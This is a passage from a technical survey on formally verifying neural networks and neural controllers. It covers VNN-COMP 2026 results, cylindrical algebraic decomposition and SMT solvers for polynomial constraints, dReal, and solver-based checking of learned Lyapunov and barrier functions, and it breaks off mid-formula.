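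Later versions make more use of neurons that can no longer switch between active and inactive under the current guesses, an idea from *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024). In *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), the developers attribute a significant improvement to this idea, new restart strategies and a parallel search.

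### The 2026 competition

Thirteen tools competed in the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026, which had 3,373 instances in 24 benchmarks. An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The best tool on each benchmark scores 100, so 2,400 is the highest possible total. These are the six leading tools in the results of Ladner and colleagues:

| Tool | Main method | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples found |
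|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds, branch-and-bound | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | Several kinds of bounds, MILP, branch-and-bound | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes, branch-and-bound | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | DPLL(T) with linear bounds | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
| NNV | Star sets | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 |
| CORA | Zonotopes, splitting | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 |

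*Zonotopes* and *star sets* are shapes that enclose all possible values of a layer. A zonotope contains every point reached by adding bounded multiples of fixed directions to a centre. A star set also allows linear constraints on these multiples.

α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 instances, or 94 percent, and Vibecheck 3,108. One benchmark on sentence classification supplied 1,080 of the instances, so the score, which weights all benchmarks equally, is the better overall measure. NeuralSAT, second in 2025, would have come third without the penalties for 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

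No entrant was based on sums of squares or Gröbner bases. Reluplex and Marabou were also absent, so NeuralSAT was the only entrant built like an SMT solver. Some other entrants used MILP as a component.

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, shows how much branching contributes. It uses gradients to search for counterexamples, then applies linear bound propagation without branching. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind the winner's 1,182, but proved only 544 properties, while the winner proved 1,982.

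The runner-up, Vibecheck, is largely the work of an AI system. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It combines known techniques with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors that its creators describe as "maybe new". Vibecheck matched or beat α,β-CROWN on 15 of the 24 benchmarks and had no penalties for wrong answers. This suggests that someone who knows the literature no longer needs years of programming to build a competitive verifier. (Bak is also an author of the competition report, as are developers of several other tools.)

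### Network size and difficulty

The networks ranged from a few hundred parameters to 138 million for VGG-16, an image classifier. The benchmarks below show what the properties allowed to vary and how many instances α,β-CROWN settled.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | What may vary | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | States in a ring-shaped region | 80 of 80 |
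| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Wide ranges of flight data | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Every pixel value, by up to 1/255 | 123 of 200 |
| Indoor object recognition | 466,000–7.4 million | 5,376 | Camera position or angle, by tiny amounts | 99 of 100 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | The whole square [−2, 2]² | 32 of 32 |
| Image generators | 500,000–68 million | 5 | Small ranges of distance and noise | 20 of 21 |
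| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | From one pixel to all of them | 18 of 18 |

The properties for the small control networks cover whole regions of operation, while those for the image classifiers cover the neighbourhood of a single picture. In the object-recognition benchmark, typical camera movements are 0.00001 metres or 0.00025 degrees.

The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. The vision transformers are among the smallest networks in the table and have the lowest success rate, while the largest network has no unsolved instances. The transformers' low success rate is partly a selection effect, because their benchmark excludes images that a simple method could already verify. It also excludes images with known counterexamples, which makes it hard to check the result of another tool, ACT, which reported all 200 properties as proved.

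The number of ReLUs whose sign is not fixed is a better guide. Many ReLUs are always active or always inactive over a given input set, so they behave like linear functions there. Bounds treat them exactly, and the search never has to split them. If only ten ReLUs can change, there are at most 1,024 cases, however many parameters the network has. In Example A, restricting x to [0.5, 1] fixes both ReLUs, and interval bounds then give the exact maximum. This probably explains much of the success with VGG-16, since changing one pixel leaves most of its ReLUs in the same state.

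A benchmark called ReluSplitter isolates this effect. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen rewrite a network so that it computes the same function with fewer fixed ReLUs. One way to do this uses the identity

z = t + ReLU(z − t) − ReLU(t − z).

If a ReLU is always active, its output equals its input z, which can be rewritten as z = t + ReLU(z − t) − ReLU(t − z). When t lies within the range of z, this replaces one fixed ReLU with two that can each be active or inactive. The function and the property stay the same, but the search may have to consider more cases. On a mixture of original and rewritten networks, SuperSimple proved 28 of the 96 properties that hold, while α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved all 96.

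The number of inputs matters because a verifier can cut a two-dimensional input space, as in the lattice networks, into small pieces, which makes even 67 million parameters manageable. With thousands of inputs, it has to split ReLUs instead. A third factor is the margin between the worst output and the forbidden region. If the margin is large, even loose bounds are enough.

*Certified training* can make networks easier to verify by adding the verifier's bounds to the training objective, which tends to fix more ReLUs as always active or always inactive and to widen the margins. Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 ended without an answer, and the rate for individual classifiers ranged from 1.32 percent to 14.33 percent.

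These timeouts are common enough to affect comparisons between networks. A wide network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, had the highest timeout rate, with changes of up to 2/255 per pixel value. The verifier certified 60.28 percent of the test images for this network and 66.04 percent for a narrower one, which had timeouts on 6.58 percent. If all the unresolved images were robust, the wide network would lead by 74.61 percent to 72.62 percent. The verification results therefore don't establish which network is more robust.

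## SMT solvers on polynomial and smooth functions

Fixing which ReLUs are active makes the controller of Example B linear, but the closed loop stays nonlinear. The plant has an x³ term and the Lyapunov function squares the state, so the negated claim contains 2x⁴ − 4x² ≥ 0. A DPLL(T) solver can still run its Boolean search, but its theory solver must decide whether polynomial equations and inequalities have a common real solution. The complete procedures SMT solvers use for this come from computer algebra.

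Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide whether any statement built from polynomial equations and inequalities over the real numbers is true. The running time of his algorithm exceeds every finite tower of powers of 2 (Ábrahám, Davenport and colleagues, 2020, *Deciding the Consistency of Non-Linear Real Arithmetic Constraints*). In 1975 George Collins published a usable alternative, *cylindrical algebraic decomposition* (CAD).

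### Cylindrical algebraic decomposition

CAD cuts space into finitely many connected pieces, called *cells*, so that no polynomial in the formula changes sign within a cell. Testing one *sample point* in each cell therefore decides the formula.

With one variable, the cells are the roots of the polynomials and the intervals between them. The negated claim of Example B is x² > 0, x² ≤ 1 and 2x⁴ − 4x² ≥ 0. The roots of 2x⁴ − 4x² = 2x²(x² − 2) are 0 and ±√2, and the limit x² ≤ 1 adds ±1. These five roots and six intervals make eleven cells, but only four satisfy 0 < x² ≤ 1. The value of 2x⁴ − 4x² is −2 at the points ±1 and −0.875 at ±1/2, the sample points for the intervals (−1, 0) and (0, 1). No cell contains a violation, so the claim is true. The proof involves no rounding, because a program can store √2 as "the root of x² − 2 between 1 and 2".

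With more variables, CAD works in two phases, *projection* and *lifting*. Suppose the control law in Example B is u = −kx with an unknown gain k. Then dV/dt = 2x²(x² − k), and we want to find which gains make this negative for 0 < |x| ≤ 1.

1. Projection eliminates x. It finds the values of k at which roots in x appear, vanish or meet. The roots are 0, ±1 and ±√k, so this happens at k = 0 and k = 1. A program gets these values from *discriminants* and *resultants*, which are polynomials in k that become zero when two roots coincide. For example, the resultant of x² − 1 and x² − k is (1 − k)².
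2. The k-line now has five cells: k < 0, k = 0, 0 < k < 1, k = 1 and k > 1. Suitable sample points are −1, 0, 1/4, 1 and 2.
3. Lifting inserts each sample point into the original polynomials, which leaves a problem in x alone. The result is a stack of cells above each cell of the k-line, 43 cells in all.

The stack above k = 2 consists of the eleven cells of Example B and contains no violation. The other four stacks each contain a violation, such as x = 1 for k = 1. The claim therefore holds exactly when k > 1. A sum-of-squares program could confirm that a given gain works, but CAD finds all the gains that work.

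CAD is slow because its projection step combines the polynomials in pairs. Counting only discriminants and resultants, 10 polynomials can produce 55, those 55 can produce 1,540, and the next projection can produce almost 1.2 million. A problem with four variables needs three projections, and the polynomials' degrees also grow. The running time is doubly exponential in the number of variables. For some problems, as Ábrahám and colleagues note, even writing down the answer takes doubly exponentially many symbols. Deciding only whether a solution exists takes singly exponential time in theory, but no program achieves this in general. CAD can take a ReLU network in its polynomial description as input, but every neuron adds a variable, so the full method is practical only for the smallest networks.

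### Computing only the cells that the search needs

A proof that no solution exists rarely needs every cell. To prove that Example B works for all gains k ≥ 2, a solver must show that no k and x satisfy k ≥ 2, x² ≤ 1 and x² ≥ k. The solver cvc5 uses *cylindrical algebraic coverings*, which Ábrahám and colleagues introduced. It might first try k = 2. The constraint x² ≤ 1 excludes x < −1 and x > 1, and x² ≥ 2 excludes the interval from −√2 to √2. These three intervals overlap and cover the whole x-line, so k = 2 allows no violation.

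The method then works out how far k can move before a gap opens in the covering. The intervals overlap as long as √k > 1, and the resultant (1 − k)² gives the limit k = 1, so a single sample excludes every k > 1. The constraint k ≥ 2 excludes every k < 2, so the k-line is covered too and the answer is UNSAT. A full decomposition for this problem has 65 cells.

Z3 uses NLSAT, a procedure by Dejan Jovanović and Leonardo de Moura that relies on similar algebra but merges it with the Boolean search. NLSAT gives values to the real variables one at a time, just as a SAT solver gives truth values to statements. When k = 2 leaves no value for x, it can learn the clause

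k ≤ 1 or x² > 1 or x² < k,

which keeps the rest of the search away from all k > 1. Coverings leave the algebra in a separate theory solver, so they fit into an ordinary DPLL(T) solver. Research on both approaches continues. *A Hybrid SMT-NRA Solver* (2025) combines the NLSAT approach with a local search that jumps between cells, and *Optimising Cylindrical Algebraic Coverings for use in SMT* (2026) treats the choice of intervals as a set covering problem.

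Faster, incomplete methods can often settle a problem without computing any cells. If the Gröbner basis of the equations contains the constant 1, the equations have no common solution. *Linearization* replaces products with new variables and adds linear facts about them as needed. In Example B, let w stand for x² and v for x⁴. The negated claim becomes 0 < w ≤ 1 and 2v − 4w ≥ 0, which a linear solver can satisfy with w = 1 and v = 2. But v should equal w², which is 1, so the solver adds the inequality v ≤ w, which is valid because w² ≤ w when 0 ≤ w ≤ 1. Now v ≥ 2w and v ≤ w contradict w > 0, which proves the claim.

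The annual SMT solver competition, SMT-COMP, has a division for such polynomial problems. In its *QF_NRA (Single Query Track)* (2024), Z3-alpha, a solver based on Z3, solved 2,813 of 3,104 problems with a limit of 20 minutes each. cvc5 solved 2,788 and had the most UNSAT answers, 1,428. Yices2 solved 2,693, 2,584 of them in under 24 seconds, so extra time helped it little. SMT-COMP's *qf nra model validation* (2025) covers a track in which solvers must also return the solutions they find. SMT-RAT won with 2,090 correct solutions to 2,777 problems. Yices2 had 2,105 correct solutions but also an error score of 435, so it is worth testing every reported counterexample on the actual system. The problems come mainly from theorem proving, program analysis and hybrid systems, so these success rates do not carry over to neural networks.

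### Sums of squares inside an SMT solver

Some polynomial problems that arise in control are easy for semidefinite programming and very hard for CAD. Roux (2018), in *Sum-of-square optimization for verification*, presents work with three colleagues that adds sums of squares to the SMT solver Alt-Ergo. The opening example is a C program with three state variables and an input between −1 and 1. At each step the program replaces the state by a linear combination, so that x₀, for instance, becomes

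0.9379x₀ − 0.0381x₁ − 0.0414x₂ + 0.0237·in.

The property to verify is that the state never leaves an ellipsoid defined by a quadratic inequality with six decimal coefficients. The CAD problem has four variables and many terms. A sum-of-squares certificate with constant multipliers needs only a 5 × 5 matrix, with one row each for the constant 1, the three state variables and the input.

For each polynomial pᵢ in the formula, Alt-Ergo keeps an interval [aᵢ, bᵢ] in which its value must lie. Every solution then satisfies (pᵢ − aᵢ)(bᵢ − pᵢ) ≥ 0. The semidefinite program looks for sums of squares rᵢ that make

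−Σrᵢ(pᵢ − aᵢ)(bᵢ − pᵢ)

positive everywhere. As with the Positivstellensatz, such rᵢ prove that there is no solution. Alt-Ergo accepts the result only if a separate check confirms that rounding errors cannot have caused it. Otherwise this step returns "unknown".

The table gives the number of UNSAT answers with a limit of 15 minutes per problem. The Flyspeck problems are inequalities from the computer-checked proof of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing.

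| Problem set | Problems | Alt-Ergo with SOS | Alt-Ergo alone | CVC4 | SMT-RAT | Yices2 | Z3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control programs in C | 67 | 63 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Quadratic | 67 | 67 | 13 | 14 | 18 | 0 | 25 |
| Flyspeck | 20 | 19 | 1 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Global optimization | 14 | 14 | 2 | 5 | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| Standard polynomial problems | 6,549 | 4,029 | 3,571 | 4,853 | 4,740 | 5,331 | 5,355 |

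The 63 proofs for control programs took 40 seconds in total, but on the standard problems Alt-Ergo with SOS proved fewer than any of the four competitors. Roux concludes that the method does not outperform symbolic solvers in general but solves problems that they cannot. The comparison used 2018 versions of the competitors, before cvc5 (the successor to CVC4) existed.

None of these control programs contains a neural network. For a ReLU controller, an SMT solver of this kind could in principle split the problem into cases by which neurons are active, and use the semidefinite program to check the polynomial inequality in each case. This would keep the matrices small but require more cases.

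### Sigmoid, tanh and sine

Tarski's theorem applies to ReLU networks and polynomial plants, but not to tanh or the sigmoid function eˣ/(eˣ + 1), because both contain the exponential function. *Tarski's exponential function problem* is the question of whether an algorithm can decide all statements about real numbers that involve eˣ. It dates from the 1950s and was still open in 2023. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie showed in 1996 that such an algorithm exists if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory, is true.

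Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, connect this problem to verification. They consider networks that may use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and

NLReLU(x) = ln(ReLU(x) + 1).

They prove that verifying these networks is decidable if and only if Tarski's exponential problem has a positive answer. One direction is straightforward, because a formula with exponentials can describe each of these activation functions. The other direction is more surprising, since a network only adds numbers, multiplies them by constants and applies activation functions, while a formula can multiply two variables. Logarithms help here because they turn products into sums. For numbers a, b and c that are at least 1, c = ab exactly if

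NLReLU(a − 1) + NLReLU(b − 1) = NLReLU(c − 1).

Similarly, for a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 1, b = eᵃ exactly if NLReLU(b − 1) = a.

The theorem does not rule out that networks with only tanh are easier to verify. *Verisig* (2018) gives a partial result of this kind, proving that reachability is decidable for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer under mild assumptions on the weights. For smooth activation functions in general, Isac and colleagues knew of no algorithm that always stops with a correct answer.

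Adding sine makes the problem undecidable in general. Since sin(x) = 0 exactly when x is a whole multiple of π, formulas with sine and π can single out the whole numbers. They can therefore express polynomial equations over whole numbers, and no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary equation of this kind has a solution. This argument requires x to range over all real numbers, so it does not apply to a pendulum whose angle stays within fixed limits.

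These results all concern exact answers. Estimating a network's largest output to within a given error is NP-complete for both ReLU and sigmoid networks, according to earlier work that Isac and colleagues cite. In theory, then, allowing a small error removes the main difference between the two kinds of network.

### Answers up to δ

The SMT solver dReal relies on such a tolerance, a number δ > 0 which the user chooses. It returns either UNSAT or δ-SAT. UNSAT means that the original formula has no solution, which proves the property. δ-SAT means that the formula has a solution if every constraint is loosened by δ, so that p ≥ 0 becomes p ≥ −δ. This solution may be a real counterexample, or it may satisfy only the loosened constraints. If only the loosened formula has a solution, either answer is correct.

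The algorithm starts with a box that contains all permitted values of the variables. It uses the constraints to shrink the box, and splits the box in two when it stops shrinking. If every box becomes empty, the answer is UNSAT. If a box becomes small enough without becoming empty, the answer is δ-SAT. This works for any function if the algorithm can compute bounds on its range over a box, including tanh and sine.

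In Example B, a violation requires 4x² ≤ 2x⁴, or x² ≤ x⁴/2. This tightens the initial bound x² ≤ 1 to x² ≤ 1/2, and repeating the step gives 1/8, 1/128 and 1/32,768. The box shrinks quickly but never becomes empty, because x = 0 satisfies 2x⁴ − 4x² ≥ 0. Only the constraint x² > 0 excludes this point, and its loosened version x² > −δ does not. dReal therefore returns δ-SAT for every δ, although the claim is true.

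A common remedy is to leave out a small region around the equilibrium. For 0.1 ≤ |x| ≤ 1, the largest value of 2x⁴ − 4x² is −0.0398, at |x| = 0.1, so any δ below 0.0398 yields a proof. Three rounds of shrinking are enough, since they give x² ≤ 1/128, which contradicts x² ≥ 0.01. This result is weaker than the original claim because it shows only that runs reach the interval [−0.1, 0.1] and stay there. In Example B, dividing by 2x² recovers the full claim. The remaining factor, x² − 2, is at most −1 on [−1, 1], so any δ below 1 works, but most learned Lyapunov functions have no such factor to divide out.

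Li and colleagues use a tolerance that loosens the condition to be proved. A code example in their tutorial checks that V(g(x)) − V(x) + 0.1V(x) is less than 10⁻⁶, instead of less than zero. This makes a proof possible at the equilibrium, but the weaker condition only guarantees that V shrinks to about 10⁻⁵, provided the run stays in the box. By contrast, dReal's tolerance can prevent the proof of a true claim, but it does not weaken the claims dReal proves.

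### Neural network verifiers as SMT solvers

Li and colleagues argue that solvers such as dReal and Z3 scale poorly partly because they make little use of GPUs. Li and colleagues use α,β-CROWN for the same kind of question. Until 2023, its branch-and-bound search worked only on ReLU networks. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) reports that this search was extended to general nonlinear functions, through a component that Ladner and colleagues list as GenBaB.

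The verifier treats a formula as a *computation graph*, a sequence of simple operations. For example, ReLU(2x − 1) + 3 consists of a multiplication, a subtraction, a ReLU and an addition. A Lyapunov condition is a larger graph that includes the controller, the plant and V. The verifier finds linear lower and upper bounds for each operation and combines these bounds, as it does for ReLU networks.

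On Example B with x in [0.1, 1], this is more precise than computing with intervals. Intervals give 2x⁴ ≤ 2 and 4x² ≥ 0.04, so the upper bound on 2x⁴ − 4x² is 1.96, which proves nothing. For linear bounds, let w = x², which lies between 0.01 and 1. On this range the graph of w² lies below the straight line through its endpoints, so w² ≤ 1.01w − 0.01. Therefore

2w² − 4w ≤ −1.98w − 0.02 ≤ −0.0398,

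which is the exact maximum, so the proof needs no splits.

*Neural network based method for solving SMT problems* (Lu, 2025) automatically translates a formula in SMT-LIB2, the standard input language of SMT solvers, into a VNN-LIB query and a network that represents the formula's constraints. α,β-CROWN then determines whether a solution exists. For Example B, the network would compute 2x⁴ − 4x², and the query would be whether some input in the permitted range gives a nonnegative output. Lu demonstrates the approach only on illustrative case studies, so it is unclear whether it can compete with Z3 or cvc5 on standard problems. Equations are a likely weak point. Bounds can show that a polynomial is never zero in a box, but a numerical search will rarely find a point where it is exactly zero.

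*Using GPUs And LLMs Can Be Satisfying for Nonlinear Real Arithmetic Problems* (Brix, Walczak and colleagues, 2026) presents GANRA, a solver that uses graphics processors only to find solutions. GANRA turns each constraint into a penalty, such as max(p, 0) for p ≤ 0, and runs gradient descent on the sum of the penalties from 10,000 random starting points at once. When the sum reaches zero, Z3 checks a small region around the point for an exact solution. A language model, OpenAI's o1-preview, writes code that groups similar operations to run in parallel. Mistakes in this code can waste time but cannot produce a false solution, because GANRA checks every candidate.

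In one set of test problems, the task is to find positive numbers at which a large polynomial f is zero. The solver GANRA searches for one point where f < 0 and another where f > 0, which is enough to prove that a solution exists because f is continuous and must be zero somewhere on the line segment between them. It proved that solutions exist for more than five times as many of these problems as the previous best solver did, in less than a twentieth of the time.

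GANRA can find counterexamples but cannot prove that none exist. On Example B, gradient descent would lead to x = 0, the only point where the total penalty is zero. Z3 would reject this point because it violates x² > 0, and GANRA would restart from new random points until it timed out.

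## Learned Lyapunov and barrier functions, and how they are checked

A program can use a counterexample to a candidate Lyapunov or barrier function as training data, although the counterexample reveals little about the closed loop itself. Many researchers therefore represent the function by a neural network, train it, and use a solver to search for states where it fails. This network is separate from the controller, and many of the systems below have no controller network.

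Semidefinite programs search for polynomial certificates and need dynamics that polynomials can describe or enclose. A neural network can represent functions of almost any shape, and training works with any dynamics. But training makes the conditions hold only at sampled states, so the proof depends entirely on the later check.

### Training on counterexamples

The usual procedure is *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis* (CEGIS).

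1. Train the candidate until it satisfies its conditions at all sampled states.
2. Let a solver search the whole region for a state that violates a condition.
3. If the solver proves that there is none, stop. The candidate is a certificate.
4. If it finds one, add this state to the samples and return to step 1.

The closed loop of Example B, dx/dt = x³ − 2x, can illustrate this with a single trainable number c. Suppose that runs start with |x| ≤ 1, that states with |x| ≥ 2 are unsafe, and that the candidate barrier is b = c − x². The signs of b are right for 1 ≤ c < 4. The remaining condition, with α = 1, is

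2x²(2 − x²) ≥ −(c − x²) wherever x² ≤ c.

It holds for c ≤ 2 and fails for every larger c. If the first round of training ends at c = 3, the solver may return a state with x² = 2.5, where b = 0.5 but db/dt = −2.5. Training then lowers c below 2.5, which removes this state from the set b ≥ 0.

If training always makes the smallest possible repair, c first drops to just under 2.5. The next counterexamples may have x² close to 2.25, then 2.125, and so on. In that case c approaches 2 but never reaches it, and the loop runs forever even though valid certificates exist. If each repair instead goes 0.1 further than necessary, c falls to 2.4, 2.1 and 1.95, and the third repair is valid.

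Real networks can also fail because they are too small to represent any certificate, because training gets stuck, or because the solver times out. dReal allows a tolerance δ, so it may return a state that doesn't violate any condition, and training on that state is useless. If the system is unsafe, no candidate can pass. So if a loop has run for hours without success, the user still doesn't know whether a certificate exists.

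FOSSIL, a tool by Alec Edwards, Andrea Peruffo and Alessandro Abate, uses this loop. In *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026), Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues ran FOSSIL ten times on each of 13 systems. On a linear system with eight states, it succeeded in eight of the ten runs and averaged 17.4 rounds and 47.7 seconds. Each round can include up to 1,000 training passes. On four systems with three to nine states and sines in their dynamics, the first candidate passed every time, so the number of states is a poor predictor of the number of rounds.

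Li and colleagues add that the loop typically needs a specially designed starting network and that the resulting certificate may be hard to verify.

### SMT solvers and mixed-integer programs

An SMT solver can take the conditions on b directly, but the formula is large because it contains the network's derivative as well as its output. For a barrier with two hidden layers of 64 neurons each, the chain rule gives the derivative with respect to each state variable as a sum of 64 × 64 = 4,096 terms. With tanh neurons, each term contains a product of two activation derivatives.

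Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues tried dReal on four trained tanh barriers in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025). dReal verified two of the three barriers with 64 + 64 neurons, in 635 and 1,820 seconds. It timed out on the other one and on the fourth barrier, which had 128 + 256 + 128 neurons.

MILP suits discrete-time loops in which the plant, the controller and V are all piecewise linear. For example, let the plant be x⁺ = x + u, the learned control law u = −0.5x and the candidate V(x) = |x|. ReLUs can represent both the law and V exactly. Then

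V(x⁺) − 0.9V(x) = 0.5|x| − 0.9|x| = −0.4|x|.

A MILP solver would find the maximum, 0, at x = 0, which proves that V shrinks by at least 10 percent at each step. In continuous time, the condition multiplies the gradient of V by the velocity, so it is not linear unless the program encloses the product. Li et al. and Vertovec et al. both say that mixed-integer methods scale poorly, but neither paper gives timings for them.

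### Z3 and sums of squares on the same barrier

Zhang and colleagues report running times for Z3 and for sums of squares on two *differential-algebraic* systems, whose states must satisfy an algebraic equation at every moment as well as differential equations. The first system is a wind turbine with three state variables. Two of them follow differential equations, and a polynomial equation of degree 4 relates the third to them.

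The barrier here is a *control barrier function*, which does not fix the control input. At each moment, a safety filter picks the input closest to the controller's output among those that keep the state in the safe set, so at least one such input must exist. In a simulation with a barrier that ignored the algebraic equation, the filter reached a point where no such input existed, and the turbine left the safe set.

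The claim to prove is therefore "for every state x there is an input u", while solvers look for a single violating point. *Farkas' lemma* removes the mismatch. If the conditions on u are linear, written Au ≤ r, then no u satisfies them exactly when some vector λ ≥ 0 has

λᵀA = 0 and λᵀr < 0.

For example, u ≤ 2 and −u ≤ −3 contradict each other, because adding them with weights λ = (1, 1) gives 0 ≤ −1. A violation is then a state x together with such a λ, and both kinds of solver can try to show that no such pair exists.

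Zhang and colleagues gave Z3 and the sum-of-squares program the same hand-designed quadratic barrier for the turbine.

| Property | Z3 | SOS, multipliers of degree 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The barrier's set lies inside the safe set | 0.01 s | 0.04 s |
| A permitted input exists inside the set | 120.65 s | 5.77 s |
| A permitted input exists at its edge | 126.08 s | 5.30 s |
| Total | 246.74 s | 11.11 s |

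This is a fair comparison of the two solvers on one problem, and the sum-of-squares solver was 22 times faster. The whole difference comes from the two properties that involve λ, which have seven variables instead of three. Degree 2 also happened to be enough for sums of squares. Degree 4 would raise the number of unknown coefficients from 870 to 16,360, and Zhang and colleagues give no time for it because it would take too much computation.

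The second system is a two-link robot arm whose tip must stay below 1.8 metres. Sums of squares took 9.47 seconds and Z3 took 5.35 seconds, but they used different barriers. The sum-of-squares barrier was the distance between the tip and the height limit, while Z3's was a tanh network whose inputs are energy terms. This network has 153 stored parameters but only four independently trained quantities, and Z3's queries have three to five variables.

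Z3 also checks only part of the proof, and Zhang and colleagues complete the rest with a separate analytic argument. In describing the experiment, they do not explain how they encoded tanh for Z3, whose complete procedure handles only polynomials. Their table marks Z3's three checks as passed, but for sums of squares it gives only running times. The two times therefore cannot be used to judge which solver is faster or whether neural barriers are easier to check than polynomial ones.

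The tip's height is hard to use as a barrier in any case, because the motors directly change the tip's acceleration, not its velocity. If the tip is at 1.8 metres and still rising, it will pass the limit whatever the controller does. For the simulation, Zhang and colleagues use a higher-order condition, which also restricts how fast the tip may approach the limit.

### Walking along the edge of a ReLU barrier

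A ReLU barrier function is linear in each activation region, so its gradient is constant within a region, but it has no gradient at the kinks between regions. Some earlier methods treat the derivative of ReLU as a step from 0 to 1. In *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025) reject this as a basis for a rigorous proof.

They prove an exact condition instead. Under mild assumptions, no run of dx/dt = g(x) leaves the set b ≥ 0 if and only if

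w · g(x) ≥ 0

at all edge points, b(x) = 0, of every region that the edge crosses or follows along a face. At a point where several regions meet, each of them must pass. An older exact method examined every combination of meeting regions, and m regions have 2ᵐ − 1 combinations.

The network of Example A outputs s = |x|, so b = 1 − s is a ReLU barrier for the loop of Example B. Its edge, where b = 0, is at x = 1 and x = −1. The rate of change of b along a run is the slope of b times the velocity. At x = 1 the slope is −1 and the velocity is 1 − 2 = −1, so the product is 1. At x = −1 the slope and the velocity are both 1, so the product is again 1. Since b increases at both points, no run that starts in [−1, 1] leaves it. The kink at x = 0 does not matter because it is not on the edge.

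To find the regions, the program starts with one state where b is positive and one where it is negative, and halves the segment between them until it locates a region on the edge. It then moves to neighbouring regions through the faces that the edge crosses, until no new region appears. For a linear system, it solves a linear program to decide whether each region contains a violation. For a nonlinear one, it first searches numerically for a violation and calls dReal if it finds none. The dReal check is much easier than with a tanh barrier because the network has been reduced to the constant vector w.

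The walk finds every region only if the edge is connected, which Ren and colleagues assume. A ring-shaped set has an inner and an outer edge, and the walk would follow only one of them. In the small case above, the edge is two separate points, and the walk would reach only one.

Ren and colleagues settled all 24 of their test cases, verifying 17 barriers and refuting seven. The older method verified five, and only on the assumption that its numerical optimizer had found the true optimum each time. The walk's running time rises steeply with the number of states. A barrier of 64 + 64 neurons took 216 seconds with two states, while one of only 20 neurons took 19,842 seconds (five and a half hours) with six.

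### Linear bounds on the derivative

Bound propagation can also check the conditions on V and b if it bounds their gradients. Vertovec and colleagues do this for barrier functions with tanh, sigmoid or ReLU activations. They enclose each activation function and its derivative between straight lines, and replace the plant with its linear approximation plus an interval that contains the error.

The remaining difficulty is multiplication, both within the chain rule and between the gradient and the velocity. If p ≥ p₀ and q ≥ q₀, then (p − p₀)(q − q₀) ≥ 0, and multiplying out gives

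pq ≥ p₀q + q₀p − p₀q₀.

The right-hand side is linear in p and q. Upper limits on p and q give a second bound of the same kind, and Vertovec and colleagues take the average of the two. For the product x · x on an interval of width h, this average is too low by at most h²/2, so halving the interval divides the largest error by four.

The verification program divides the state space into *simplices*, which are triangles when there are two states. A linear function on a triangle takes its smallest value at a corner, so evaluating it at the three corners gives its minimum. If the bounds neither prove the condition nor reveal a violation, the program divides the triangle in two by splitting its longest edge. A graphics processor handles many triangles at once.

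On the two barriers that dReal could verify, this method took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, more than 300 times faster than dReal. It also verified the two on which dReal had timed out, in 25 and 145 seconds. The comparison gives no dReal times for two further systems, which have a control input. One took 5.9 seconds. The other, presumably the cart-pole (a cart that balances a pole, with four states), took 2,147 seconds and more than three million regions. The graphics processor was an inexpensive 2016 model, so current hardware should be considerably faster.

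α,β-CROWN works in a similar way. It adds the steps that compute the gradient to its computation graph and bounds them like any other operation. For a continuous-time Lyapunov function, Li and colleagues choose two levels c₁ < c₂ and check that, for every x in a box,

dV/dt ≤ −κV or V < c₁ or V > c₂.

They also check that runs point inward wherever the set V ≤ c₂ touches the edge of the box. In Example B, with V = x², κ = 1, c₁ = 0.01, c₂ = 1 and the box [−1, 1], both checks succeed. As in the dReal proof that leaves out the states near the equilibrium, the checks show only that runs reach [−0.1, 0.1] and stay there.

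Disturbances, such as wind, become additional inputs to the graph. Suppose they can add at most ν to V at each step, so that V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ν. If V(x) ≤ ρ and ν ≤ κρ, then V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)ρ + κρ = ρ. The state therefore remains in the set V ≤ ρ, although it may never settle at the equilibrium.

Li and colleagues present α,β-CROWN as an alternative to sums of squares, SMT and MILP, which they say typically scale poorly. They belong to the group that develops α,β-CROWN, and their tutorial contains no comparative timings. Vertovec and colleagues' measurements support the criticism of dReal, although they too were testing their own method. The case against sums of squares is weaker, given the wind turbine result. An independent comparison should be easy to run, since α,β-CROWN can now read dReal scripts after a one-line change.

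### Training with sets

Verifiers that compute bounds can also be used during training. Kranzlmüller and colleagues train on whole sets of states instead of sampled states, and use guaranteed bounds on the network's output instead of its values at single points. Their training loss has three terms, for the starting states, the unsafe states and the edge b = 0. Each term is positive whenever the bounds fail to prove the corresponding condition. When the total loss reaches zero, the bounds prove all three conditions, so the barrier needs no separate check.

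With b = c − x² in Example B, the edge is at x² = c, where b changes at the rate 2c(2 − c). This rate must be positive, so the third term of the loss is

max(0, 2c(c − 2) + ε),

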